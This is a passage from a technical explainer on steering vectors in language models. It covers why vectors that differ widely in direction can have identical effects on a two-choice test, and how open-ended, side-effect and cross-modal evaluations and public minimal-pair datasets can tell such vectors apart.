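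where $g$ is the gradient of $m$. If $u$ is at right angles to $g$, then $g \cdot u = 0$, and adding $v + u$ has the same effect as adding $v$.

For example, let $g = (2, 1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 0, 0)$, so steering with $v$ raises $m$ by 2. The vector $u = (1, -2, 5)$ is at right angles to $g$, so steering with $v + u = (2, -2, 5)$ also raises $m$ by 2. The cosine similarity between $v$ and $v + u$ is only 0.35.

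Testing more prompts narrows the choice, because $u$ has to be at right angles to the gradient for each of them. But 500 prompts rule out at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,596. The argument assumes that the linear approximation holds, which it may not for a large $u$, and that the test records only one number per prompt. Side-effect tests, which also record other words, whole answers or other behaviors, will detect effects from many choices of $u$, so they help to distinguish vectors that a two-choice test cannot.

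Stoehr and colleagues found direct evidence of this ambiguity. When they trained steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time. The change in the activation's length at each location was more consistent. This is what we would expect from the argument, given so many adjustable values and so little data.

The low cosine similarities between vectors from different question formats are weaker evidence, because those vectors were not strictly equivalent. Their average effects were similar, but their effects on individual questions often correlated poorly and sometimes negatively, so a test on individual questions could tell them apart.

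This limits what a researcher can conclude when a difference-in-means vector works, though the vector is not arbitrary, since the same pairs always give the same result. Changing the model's answer with a vector does not prove that the model normally uses that direction, as the control tasks with "dog" and "give" also showed.

### From two answers to open-ended text

A vector that shifts the choice between "A" and "B" may have little effect on longer answers, or may damage them. The two kinds of test also define success differently. Ong and colleagues accept a vector if it changes the average rating of its behavior in generated text, even if it moves the rating the wrong way on many individual prompts. The number of vectors that passed therefore cannot be compared directly with the 29% to 43% of two-choice samples that moved the wrong way.

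AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests steering on open-ended instructions. Each output gets three ratings, and if any of them is zero, the whole score is zero. A vector that makes the model repeat a concept in unreadable text therefore scores zero, although it could score well on a logit difference. In the original comparison, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods, and difference-in-means steered better than SAE features.

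A vector can also be tested outside text. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, which uses the pairs about young and old engineers, reports vectors that steer both text and images. Word probabilities alone would not easily explain this, because making the word "old" more likely does not make a face in a picture look older. The vectors could still carry a confound that text and images share, such as the link between age and gender in Ekin and Gandelsman's first vectors.

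Researchers can run many of these tests with existing pairs. BLiMP and its Chinese and Russian counterparts, SLING and RuBLiMP, supply the grammaticality pairs in the similarity study, and CausalGym supplies counterfactual pairs. The 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviors come from Model-Written Evaluations, a public collection, and contain 1,000 questions each. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* comes with the activation differences for its models, so researchers can study agreement between pairs without rerunning the models.
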